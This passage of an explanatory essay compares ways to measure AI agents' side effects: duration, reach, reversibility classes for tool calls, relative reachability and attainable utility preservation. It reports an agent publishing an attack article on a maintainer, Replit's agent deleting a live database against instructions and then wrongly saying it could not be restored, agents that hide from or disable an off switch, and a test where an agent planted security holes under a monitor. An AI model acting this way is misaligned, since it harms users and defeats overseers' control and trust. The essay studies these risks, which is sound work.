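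One of the copies, a story in Ars Technica, introduced new errors. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives reporter Benj Edwards's explanation. He was ill with a fever and had tried to extract quotes from Shambaugh's post with an AI tool, which refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and printed it as Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica withdrew the story within two days and later fired Edwards. Shambaugh reported that the correction also misled some readers, who took it to mean that the facts of the original incident were wrong.

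Nobody corrected the agent's article in the same way. The agent apologised on GitHub and on its blog, but left the article up. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record.

It is hard to say how much of this reach to attribute to the agent. None of this would have happened without its article, so all of it counts as the agent's effect under an inaction baseline, including the invented quotes. But Shambaugh also spread the story on purpose, spending hours on the first post to get an accurate version out quickly. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of failures involving AI, files one of Shambaugh's posts and Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) under separate incidents. Someone who looked up only the first incident could miss the second.

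### What no log recorded

Shambaugh, with help from a reader, used GitHub's public records to reconstruct the agent's 59 hours of activity. The agent worked at regular intervals day and night, which suggests that software was running the account. The records could not show whether a person had told it to attack. The operator denied this and said that most of their messages to the agent were only a few words long, but the public has only the operator's account of those messages. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent.

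The companies whose models the agent used could not easily have settled the question either. The operator had switched between models from different providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. An agent identifier would have added little, because the agent openly described itself as one. It lacked a link to a responsible person. In an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and might still fail.

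The effects that worried Shambaugh most would not appear in any of these logs. He told Weiss that the attack itself did not bother him and that he did not consider it libellous, but he was concerned that other people would read it and form the wrong opinion. A server can record that someone opened the article, but not whether they believed it. Shambaugh also imagined a future employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application, and the chatbot finding the article and advising against him. If that happened, the employer might reject him without ever mentioning the article.

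He tried to test this by asking several chatbots to research the incident, but safety filters often ended the conversation. In comments under Shambaugh's third post, two readers suggested another reason, that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a piece of text that makes Claude models refuse to continue. If they were right, people's reactions to the article had made it harder for some AI systems to read about it.

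### Comparing near with far

When researchers can't follow an effect from one person to the next, they can compare groups at different distances from where it started. They use the term "spillovers" for effects on people or places that did not receive a treatment. In a well-known study of spillovers, *Worms* (2004), Miguel and Kremer examined deworming pills in 75 primary schools in western Kenya.

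Infected children contaminate soil and water, so treating the pupils of one school could also protect children at the next. The programme reached a third of the schools in 1998, a third in 1999 and the rest in 2001. Because the order was effectively random, some schools had many treated pupils nearby in a given year, and others had few. Miguel and Kremer accounted for the total number of pupils living nearby, to avoid confusing the effect of treated neighbours with that of living in a crowded area.

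For every 1,000 additional treated pupils within 3 km of a school, the share of its children with moderate or heavy infections was 26 percentage points lower. For treated pupils between 3 and 6 km away, the difference was 14 points. In 2015, Aiken and colleagues published a re-analysis that corrected errors in the original computer code, including one that had left some schools out of the count of neighbours. The effect within 3 km held up, but the effect between 3 and 6 km could no longer be distinguished from zero, so the original estimate of how far the pills' protection extended had depended on a mistake in the code.

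The company could test its server setting in a similar way. Engineers would apply the setting to ten of its 50 servers, chosen at random, then compare unchanged servers that share storage with a changed one against unchanged servers that don't. They would measure distance by the number of shared systems between two servers rather than physical distance, because trouble spreads through those systems. The company could also send a harmless email to randomly chosen customers, then ask the others what they had heard, starting with those who do business with a recipient. It would be unethical to run such an experiment with an article attacking a person, so in cases like Shambaugh's, investigators can only study what happened.

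### Patterns that look like distant effects

Without random assignment, an action's effects can easily seem to spread farther than they did. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the action, such as a shared climate, employer or network cable. If places near the action differ from those farther away for such reasons, the difference can look like an effect that spread.

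Suppose the company has ten buildings with 20 servers in each. After the agent changes a setting, an engineer compares the average reading from the 100 servers in the five nearest buildings with the average from the 100 in the other five. Readings from servers in the same building have a correlation of 0.5, while different buildings vary independently. The standard deviation of each average is then √(1 + 19 × 0.5), or 3.2, times what it would be if all the servers were independent. An engineer who ignores this and counts any difference of at least 2 standard errors as a distant effect expects a false alarm in about 5% of cases where the setting did nothing. The real rate is about 54%.

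Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) found evidence of the same problem in economic history. Economists have published many studies in which something that happened to a place centuries ago, such as forced labour, appears to explain how rich or trusting its people are today. Kelly re-examined 27 of these studies from leading journals, replacing the historical variable with random values that were similar in neighbouring places but had no connection with history. In most of the studies, this artificial noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real history did. When both variables were noise, standard tests could exaggerate the strength of the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

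When noise also fits the data well, the usual test cannot distinguish a historical claim from a coincidence of geography, though the claim may still be true. The problem is less serious for studies like the one in Kenya, where the order of treatment did not depend on location. Müller and Watson's *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) supports Kelly's concern with a mathematical analysis. When two unrelated variables both change gradually across a map, tests often find a link between them, even with the standard corrections for clustering. One remedy Müller and Watson study is to analyse differences between neighbouring places instead of the values themselves.

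An engineer could apply Kelly's check to the ten buildings by generating sets of random values that are similar within each building, then counting how often they predict slow servers at least as well as distance from the agent's change does. If they often do, the apparent reach is not good evidence of an effect.

A researcher could easily make the same mistake with the article about Shambaugh. Suppose they counted angry comments about AI agents in other open-source projects and found a jump in the week after 11 February. OpenClaw had come out about two weeks before Shambaugh's first post, and many projects were already struggling with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. Some of the anger would have come without the article, and the projects that discussed the article most may have been those that already had the most trouble with agents.

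## Comparison with reversibility

Estimating duration and reach takes version histories, paired runs or experiments, and much of that work can only happen after the agent has acted. A manager deciding whether to approve an action doesn't have such data, but can ask whether anyone could undo it. For example, an engineer can easily restore a server setting if somebody recorded the old value, but nobody can take back a spreadsheet that 40 customers have read. The tool's name and arguments (for an email, the recipients and the text) are often enough to tell whether an action can be undone.

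Knowing whether an action can be undone also helps a manager decide whether to approve it. The manager can let an action go ahead and correct mistakes later if the agent can undo it, but if nobody can, the approval is the last chance to prevent a mistake. The manager doesn't need to forecast how long the effects will last, which is difficult. The models in Rahman and colleagues' study could hardly predict when developers would change an agent's files.

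Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, build a theory on this for users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
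- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, have neither.

If the new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to compensate for its effects. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy them. A more capable agent can't recall a sent email or reverse a settled payment any better than a less capable one, so a company that wants more room to correct mistakes needs different tools, such as a booking system that allows cancellations.

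### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested on the sushi and the vase, turns reversibility into a number. It starts from R(x; y), which measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise it is γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ (gamma) is a number no greater than 1. If the outcome of a step is uncertain, R is the expected value under the agent's best plan. When γ is 1, R depends only on whether the agent can reach y, not on how many steps it takes.

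Let b be the baseline state, c the state after the agent's action, and n the number of possible states. Then:

penalty = (1/n) × the sum, over every state s, of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Because of the maximum with zero, states that have become easier to reach don't offset the losses.

Suppose the agent finds a table of old orders that slows down the report. The table can be in the database, in an archive, or deleted with no copy. The agent can move it between the database and the archive, and can delete it from either, but can't bring it back after that. With γ at 0.9, the values of R are:

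| Starting from | To "in the database" | To "in the archive" | To "deleted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In the archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent had done nothing, the table would still be in the database. Archiving the table lowers the reachability of only that state from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deleting it lowers reachability by 1 for that state and by 0.9 for the archived state, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. With γ at 1, the penalty is 0 for archiving and about 0.67 for deleting.

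Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, which it does, but not by much. Suppose a database has 100 tables, each either present or gone forever, and γ is 1. Deleting one table rules out half of the combinations the agent could otherwise have reached, so the penalty is 0.5. Deleting a second raises it to 0.75, and deleting all 100 raises it to just under 1, which is less than twice the penalty for deleting one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could correct the problem if somebody knew which weights to use.

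The exact measure is impractical for anything more complicated than a grid world, because the agent needs R for every pair of states. A server with 20 on/off settings has about a million states, and so about a trillion pairs.

The result also depends on how a designer describes the states. An agent that could delete the spreadsheet from all 40 mailboxes could return to the baseline if the description covers only the mailboxes' contents, but not if it includes what the customers know. The measure would also miss the unused access token. With γ at 1, the penalty is zero because the agent can cancel the token at any time and, until then, the token only adds to what the agent can reach.

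### Five classes for tool calls

Current work on language-model agents mostly labels the tools instead of using a state graph. Waghmare and Sufi define five Reversibility Classes to help decide which tool calls need a person's approval. The examples in the table come from their registry, which lists real tools and the class of each.

| Class | What it would take to recover | Example |
|---|---|---|
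| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Committing a change to a local version history |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab |
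| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Changing rows in a database |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the actor can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Changing the server setting can meet all three if the agent saves the old value first and keeps its permission to change settings. If the company has a log of the old value but has since withdrawn the agent's permission, the change fails the second condition.

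The emailed spreadsheet fails the third because it is a disclosure, so its effect is that someone has learned something. A company using the classes may move a tool to a lower class if it records a reason, for example that the tool now saves a copy before each edit, but it may not do this for a disclosure.

Unlike Waghmare and Sufi, Zhai and colleagues class email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Each view seems right for some emails. If the agent gave customers the wrong time for a meeting, a correction repairs nearly all of the damage. If it revealed another customer's price, a correction would only draw attention to the price. Somebody has to read the text and know what is confidential to tell these cases apart, so Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule is safer for a program that can only check which tool the agent is calling.

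Their rule has a gap, though, because it applies only when the purpose of the action is to deliver something to outsiders. When a notification is incidental, the class depends only on whether someone can restore the thing that changed. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar might therefore get a low class even if the calendar automatically emails the new title to every guest. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts such notifications may choose a higher class.

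### How well the labels hold up

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. A tool's class normally reflects the broadest effect it can have, and written rules lower the class for particular arguments that are known to be harmless. A program applies these rules without using a language model, and assigns unrecognised tools to R4 unless they come with hints from a trusted source. The rules have to be narrow because, for example, a database command that starts with SELECT usually just reads data but can call a function that changes something, so the first word isn't enough to put the command in R0.

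The protocol lets toolmakers attach hints, called annotations, to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and compared them with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The hints gave a stricter class for 85 of these and a more lenient one for 33. Ten tools that the registry put in R4 had hints that translated into R0, the harmless class. No combination of hints translates into R2, because the protocol has no hint for an action that someone can compensate for at a known cost.

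We can't tell from this comparison which label is right. The registry is a draft that its makers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools and assigned a class to 148. Only 75 of those ratings (51%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. For 139 tools, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches, so the review wasn't independent and the match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy.

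The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry puts in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them. Sufi's ratings kept only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in that class, which is for actions whose effects can be undone exactly. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who would carry out the recovery, which depend more on the company using the tool than on the tool itself. The strongest case for reversibility was that a manager can judge it from the tool and its arguments. That seems to hold for actions that clearly change nothing and those that clearly can't be taken back, but much less for everything else.

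An agent can take the same action, closing a browser tab, and whether the user can recover typed text will depend on the browser and the page. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab in Chromium or Firefox restored text typed into a plain text box, but in Safari the box came back empty. All three browsers lost text typed into a rich editor, the kind with formatting, if the page had not saved it.

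Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs, to see when their system would have asked for approval. In ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before any action that writes something, so the finer classes didn't save people any work. But the system did better on the 29 successful attacks in which the researchers could identify a harmful action. It would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The 11 extra cases all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read data it could pass on to the site.

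### Searching for the undo in advance

A label indicates that an undo should exist but doesn't specify the steps. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for those steps before the agent acts. Somebody first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes one or more actions, the program works backwards from the last, looking for an inverse of each and checking the conditions against the current records.

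Each inverse gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets the confidence value the list's author assigned it, usually close to 1. Compensation scores lower, in proportion to what it loses. An irreversible step, or one with side effects outside the system, scores 0. A plan's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the program rejects any plan below 0.80.

Suppose an agent at an airline wants to change one booking and cancel another. It can change the first booking back, so that step scores 0.99. The cancellation scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the author is 90% confident that rebooking works and counts the cancellation fee as a 10% loss. The whole plan scores 0.81, and the program allows it. If the agent adds an email to the passenger, the plan's score falls to 0 and the program refuses all three steps.

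Kang and colleagues tested six language models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. With the program, the average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points at the airline, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models that had scored highest there without the program scored lower with it. At the shop, the program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers can have good reasons to request.

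Even the gains at the airline may not come from the search for an undo. In one variant, the program accepted only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so the program refused almost every change, yet the tested model's score still rose by 0.087. The full version gained 0.080 in the same tests. An agent that often makes wrong changes will do better if something stops it from making any. The program never carried out the undo steps it found, and a task score doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented, so we don't yet know whether this kind of search makes agents safer.

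### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, based on data from late 2025 and early 2026 from customers who build their own agents on Claude models. A Claude model classified each call, with access to the instructions and the conversation up to that point. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the data by hand. It also could not tell real actions from tests, so some apparently irreversible actions may have happened only in a simulation.

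The figure is also a share of calls rather than jobs, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for far more than one that sends a single email. Software engineering made up almost half of the sample. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, but if they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls in a job would have a 55% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.992^100).

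Waghmare and Sufi's registry, from November 2026, gives a newer figure, but for the share of available tools that are in R4. It puts 115 of its 536 tools (21.5%) there, including more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because agents can call a tool that reads files thousands of times for every email they send. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would class as compensable, so Zhai and colleagues' definition would probably give a smaller share than Anthropic's.

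### Lasting, irreversible, both or neither

Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how long its effects stay detectable. Suppose the observer is an engineer who can inspect the current state of the company's systems and the customers' mailboxes, and an effect counts as lasting if this engineer could still detect it after a month. The actions from the slow report then fall into four groups, according to whether they are reversible and whether their effects last. The deleted log is a new example, added because none of the earlier actions fits its group.

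| | Someone can restore the earlier state | Nobody can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectable after a month** | The server setting, the unused token and newly merged code | The emailed spreadsheet |
| **Not detectable after a month** | The cleared cache on one server | A deleted temporary log |

The two measures agree about the cache, which refills by itself, and about the spreadsheet. They disagree about the other two cells.

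The company wipes the temporary log every night. If the agent deletes it in the afternoon, nobody can get it back, but the difference from a baseline in which the agent did nothing lasts only a few hours. In most cases that short duration is a better guide to risk than the irreversibility, and requiring a manager to approve every such deletion would waste a lot of time. But if an engineer needed the log that afternoon to find out why customers' payments were failing, those few hours would matter, and neither measure would reflect that.

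Duration is more useful for the server setting and the token. Both are easy to undo, so a manager who looks only at reversibility would let the agent proceed. But somebody has to notice a change before they can undo it, and nobody has a particular reason to look for either one. An engineer who grades the token by duration would see that it may never expire, and could set an expiry date or schedule a reminder to cancel it. Reach also indicates how many people would need to know if a change were undone. Changing the memory setting back would affect four other programs, whose owners may have adjusted them to the new setting by then.

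Reversibility is a better measure of risk than duration for changes that people want to keep. By this measure, a repair is no riskier for continuing to work, as long as someone could remove it.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

An action can also move from one cell to another over time. The agent's merged code is easy to remove on the first day, but after three months colleagues have written other code that relies on it, and removing it would break that code.

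Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a small scale. In one set of tests, an agent made a mistaken edit to a file, and a colleague then added to a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the mistake but also erased the colleague's addition, in all four versions of the test file. A more cautious procedure, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, kept the colleague's work but left the mistake in place. A third procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

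The same thing happened with other tools. An agent created a database table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared it with the starting state would have reported a perfect recovery. In a version history, the usual undo command removes the latest commit. By the time someone ran it, the latest commit was the colleague's, so the command took the colleague's commit out of the history and left the agent's where it was. (The colleague's file itself stayed on the disk.)

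Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often an undo goes wrong in practice. But a simple calculation suggests how quickly the risk could grow. Suppose colleagues edit a file once every five working days on average, at random times. The chance that nobody has edited it t days after the agent's change is

e^(−t/5)

This gives 82% after one day, 37% after five days and 2% after 20. If ten times as many people work on the file, each editing as often as before, the chance after one day is 14%. Whether someone can simply restore the old version therefore depends on both how long the change stays in place and how many people it reaches. This may be the best argument for estimating duration and reach even in a company that cares only about reversibility.

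Reversing an action can also mean discarding the agent's own later work. When a user's new instructions conflict with something an agent has already done, Zhai and colleagues have the agent resume from just before the earliest conflicting action. They prove that this takes the least effort if going back further never takes less. In tests with simulated tools, their agent did about as well as one that started over, and it discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. It still has to discard more work when the conflicting action came earlier. Their calculation leaves out anything that other people have built in the meantime.

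### The deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been using the agent to build an app and had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

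The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts from 18 July, in which he reported the deletion and then, on the same day, that the rollback had worked. According to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the data.

The mistaken answer matters for any scheme that relies on an agent to judge what it can undo. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's statement had he known what he has since learned about AI. If he had believed it, he might have started again from nothing while a working backup existed. SaaStr noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. The public documentation did describe the rollback feature, and The Stack quoted its warning that a rollback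 discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database. The rollback that saved Lemkin's data could therefore have erased a colleague's later work, as Waghmare and Sufi's saved files did.

The deletion counts as recoverable because there was a backup. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes it would probably be R3, since a person had to carry out the rollback. But restoring the records did not end the effects. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from those holding live data, so that an agent working on an app could no longer delete the app's customer records. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation.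 The separation lasted longer than the news coverage. Replit's documentation from after December 2025 still describes two kinds of database running on different infrastructure.

An error also remains in the public record. AI-generated text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", so anyone who relies on the entry will believe that the data was never recovered.

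An investigator who looked only at the database would have found a gap that closed within about a day. One who also followed Replit's product and the press would find effects more than a year later. That investigator would have to count the separated databases along with the false record, even though the separation protects other customers. Most of these later effects came from Lemkin's decision to post about the deletion. If he had restored the data and told nobody, the agent's action would have been just as reversible, but its effects would have spread much less.

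## Comparison with attainable utility

Relative reachability gives the unused access token a penalty of zero, because creating the token only adds to what the agent can do. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It treats impact as a change in somebody's ability to get what they want, rather than a change in the state of the world, which is what duration, reach and reversibility describe.

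### Stars, keys and a pile of money

In the forum post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues that an event is a big deal to people if it changes what they can achieve, however much or little it changes physically. For example, losing your keys can spoil your day although it moves only a few grams of metal, whereas jumbling up stars that nobody can ever reach would move an enormous amount of matter and make no difference to anyone.

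In the post, Turner also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first as they are now and then with no idea what anything is made of. He predicts that the bonus would feel equally important both times, so the feeling can't depend on a detailed description of the world. Something must physically change for an event to matter, but a bigger physical change doesn't necessarily matter more.

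In a comment under TurnTrout's post, Kaj Sotala gave the example of somebody moving a pile of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri, more than four light-years away. The owner couldn't spend the money before the move and can't spend it afterward, so the move has no impact on the owner.

These examples count against measuring impact by the raw size of a footprint. They count less against measuring it by what a well-chosen observer could detect, since the owner of the keys will notice the loss at the front door. But an astronomer could detect the rearranged stars for as long as they shone, so the measure still depends on choosing observers who would notice what matters and little else. AUP tries to avoid that choice by measuring ability directly.

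### The penalty, term by term

In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described the task as a partial goal, such as crossing a room, that leaves out what the agent shouldn't break on the way. AUP keeps the partial goal and subtracts a penalty, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define like this:

penalty = the sum, over every auxiliary goal i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

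scale = the sum, over every auxiliary goal i, of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

- s is the present state, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
- R(s, a) is the reward for the task itself.
- An auxiliary goal is one that the designer adds only to measure impact. It can be random.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i. It is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a and then pursued the goal as well as it could. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number just below 1.
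- λ (lambda) sets how much impact matters compared with the task, as μ did in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

Dividing the penalty by the scale makes the units of reward irrelevant. If a designer doubled the reward for every auxiliary goal, the penalty and the scale would both double, and the agent would behave as before.

Random goals can help because many goals depend on the same things. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it becomes worse at making every product that needs the machine. The designer probably wants some of those products. A robot that protects its ability to pursue many goals therefore tends to protect its ability to do what the designer intended, even if nobody has specified what that is.

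The reason to penalize the agent for becoming more able is less obvious. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal. If only losses were penalized, the agent could hide without penalty.

### The token and the email

The contrast with duration and reach shows up in two of the actions from the slow report. The values in this table are invented.

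| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After creating the token | After emailing 40 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the report loading quickly | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run large calculations on the company's servers | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Win new orders from customers | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Total change | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 14/30 = 0.47 | 1/30 = 0.03 |

The token gives the agent access to servers and customer records that it couldn't use before. The email irritates a few customers, who pay less attention to the agent's later messages. By this measure, the token has 14 times as much impact as the email. But the email ranks higher on duration and reach, because it leaves copies in 40 mailboxes while the token leaves one line in a log.

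AUP's ranking depends on counting gains. If the penalty counted only losses, the token would score 0 and the email 1. An engineer worried about what the agent might do next should probably count both gains and losses, but one who cares only about damage already done has less reason to count gains.

The table's figures for the token are also right only if the agent's permission to create tokens is about to run out. In the formula, the agent does nothing for only one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal. If it can create a token whenever it likes, it could do nothing now and create one a moment later. With γ at 0.996, the value in the researchers' experiments, the second goal would then be worth 16 × 0.996 = 15.9 after doing nothing, and creating the token now would change that value by less than 0.1.

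Turner and colleagues found the same weakness with an off switch that an agent had two steps to disable. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for a step is worth 249 because the agent can still disable the switch in the next one. The penalty is the difference, 1 point, whereas comparing the agent with one that had been shut down would give 250. Their remedy is to compare inaction rollouts, which for the token would have to run past the date the agent loses its permission.

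### Five small grid worlds

The first experiments put an agent in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Three of them resemble the box, vase and off-switch tests that Krakovna and colleagues used. In the fourth, the agent could bump into a person, and in the fifth, it could block a pallet on its way to someone. The agents planned nine steps ahead, except those with no penalty. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals by default.

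| Method | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
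| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better quantity than reachability. Relative reachability fails the off-switch test because it counts only losses, and the vase test because Turner and colleagues ran it with the inaction baseline. They expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. AUP's clearer advantage is that the agent has less to learn, since it needs one set of values for each auxiliary goal instead of a value for every pair of states.

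In the box test, just five random goals were enough. If different goals required different things, a designer would have to draw a huge number of them before finding one that resembled "don't jam the box in the corner".

The experiments also bear on Armstrong and Levinstein's fear that there might be no setting at which the agent is neither useless nor dangerous. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ. The agent never finished when λ was above 1, and it began to cause side effects in the box test when λ was very small. Values in between worked, though each world had only a few moves and one thing the agent could spoil.

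Nayebi's later paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a version of AUP with separate terms for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a less important term can't override a more important one. The agent's acceptance of shutdown therefore doesn't depend on the AUP penalty alone.

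### One random goal in SafeLife

In 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* extended AUP from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. Assigning a random reward to each state was no longer practical, so the agent took 100,000 random steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number high, which had no obvious connection to the fragile green patterns the agent was supposed to leave alone.

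The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Somewhat higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns near random generators | 111% as much | 39% as many |

The gains are uneven and depend on the boards. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, the opposite of the result in the small grid worlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

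They also tried Wainwright and Eckersley's cruder penalty on changed cells. It prevented more side effects than AUP when the agent was removing patterns and on the boards with more green cells, two tasks where little moved unless the agent moved it. Near the random generators, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This result may support Turner's view that counting changes in the world is a mistake, though the starting-state baseline could explain the failure just as well.

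The paper also proves a link between AUP and reversibility. If the agent can move between two states in k steps in either direction, their values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. With γ at 0.97 and k at 5, that limit is 4.7, while the highest possible value is 33.3. AUP therefore penalizes the agent little for changing a server setting that it can switch back and forth, but may penalize it heavily for cancelling a token that it cannot replace.

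An agent's action may have distant effects that don't change the values of its auxiliary goals, in which case the penalty is zero. The researchers mention this limitation among their plans for future work, and it may be the most important result for anyone interested in reach.

### Scores in place of goals

A language-model agent has no table of values for each goal, so AUP's formula is hard to apply to it directly. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati kept the shape of the formula and replaced the values with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model, a simple rule or a person. From the agent's proposals and the cautious default, their method picks the action with the highest value of

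U(a) − λ × the sum, over every overseer i, of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|

U is the agent's own score for the action, and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good. The penalty for an action is large if many of them rate it very differently from the default.

After each action, a person or system reports a loss, ℓ, of 1 for a bad outcome or 0 for a good one. The method then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the rate of bad outcomes the company will tolerate and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good outcomes therefore cancel one bad one, and λ holds steady when one action in 20 goes wrong.

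The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Let L be a value of λ so high that the agent always chooses the default, which by assumption never causes a loss. Once λ reaches L, it can only fall, so it never rises above L + η. But λ is also its starting value, λ₀, plus η times the sum of every ℓ − α so far. Putting the two together, after T actions

share of bad outcomes ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

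This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a hypothetical case with L = 3, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and α = 5%, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and falls towards 5% as the agent takes more.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches. When writing the most thorough patch, the agent had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to plant a security hole. The least thorough patch served as the default. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each patch along with four random files from the project and scored it using ten calls.

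| Choice of patch | Patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

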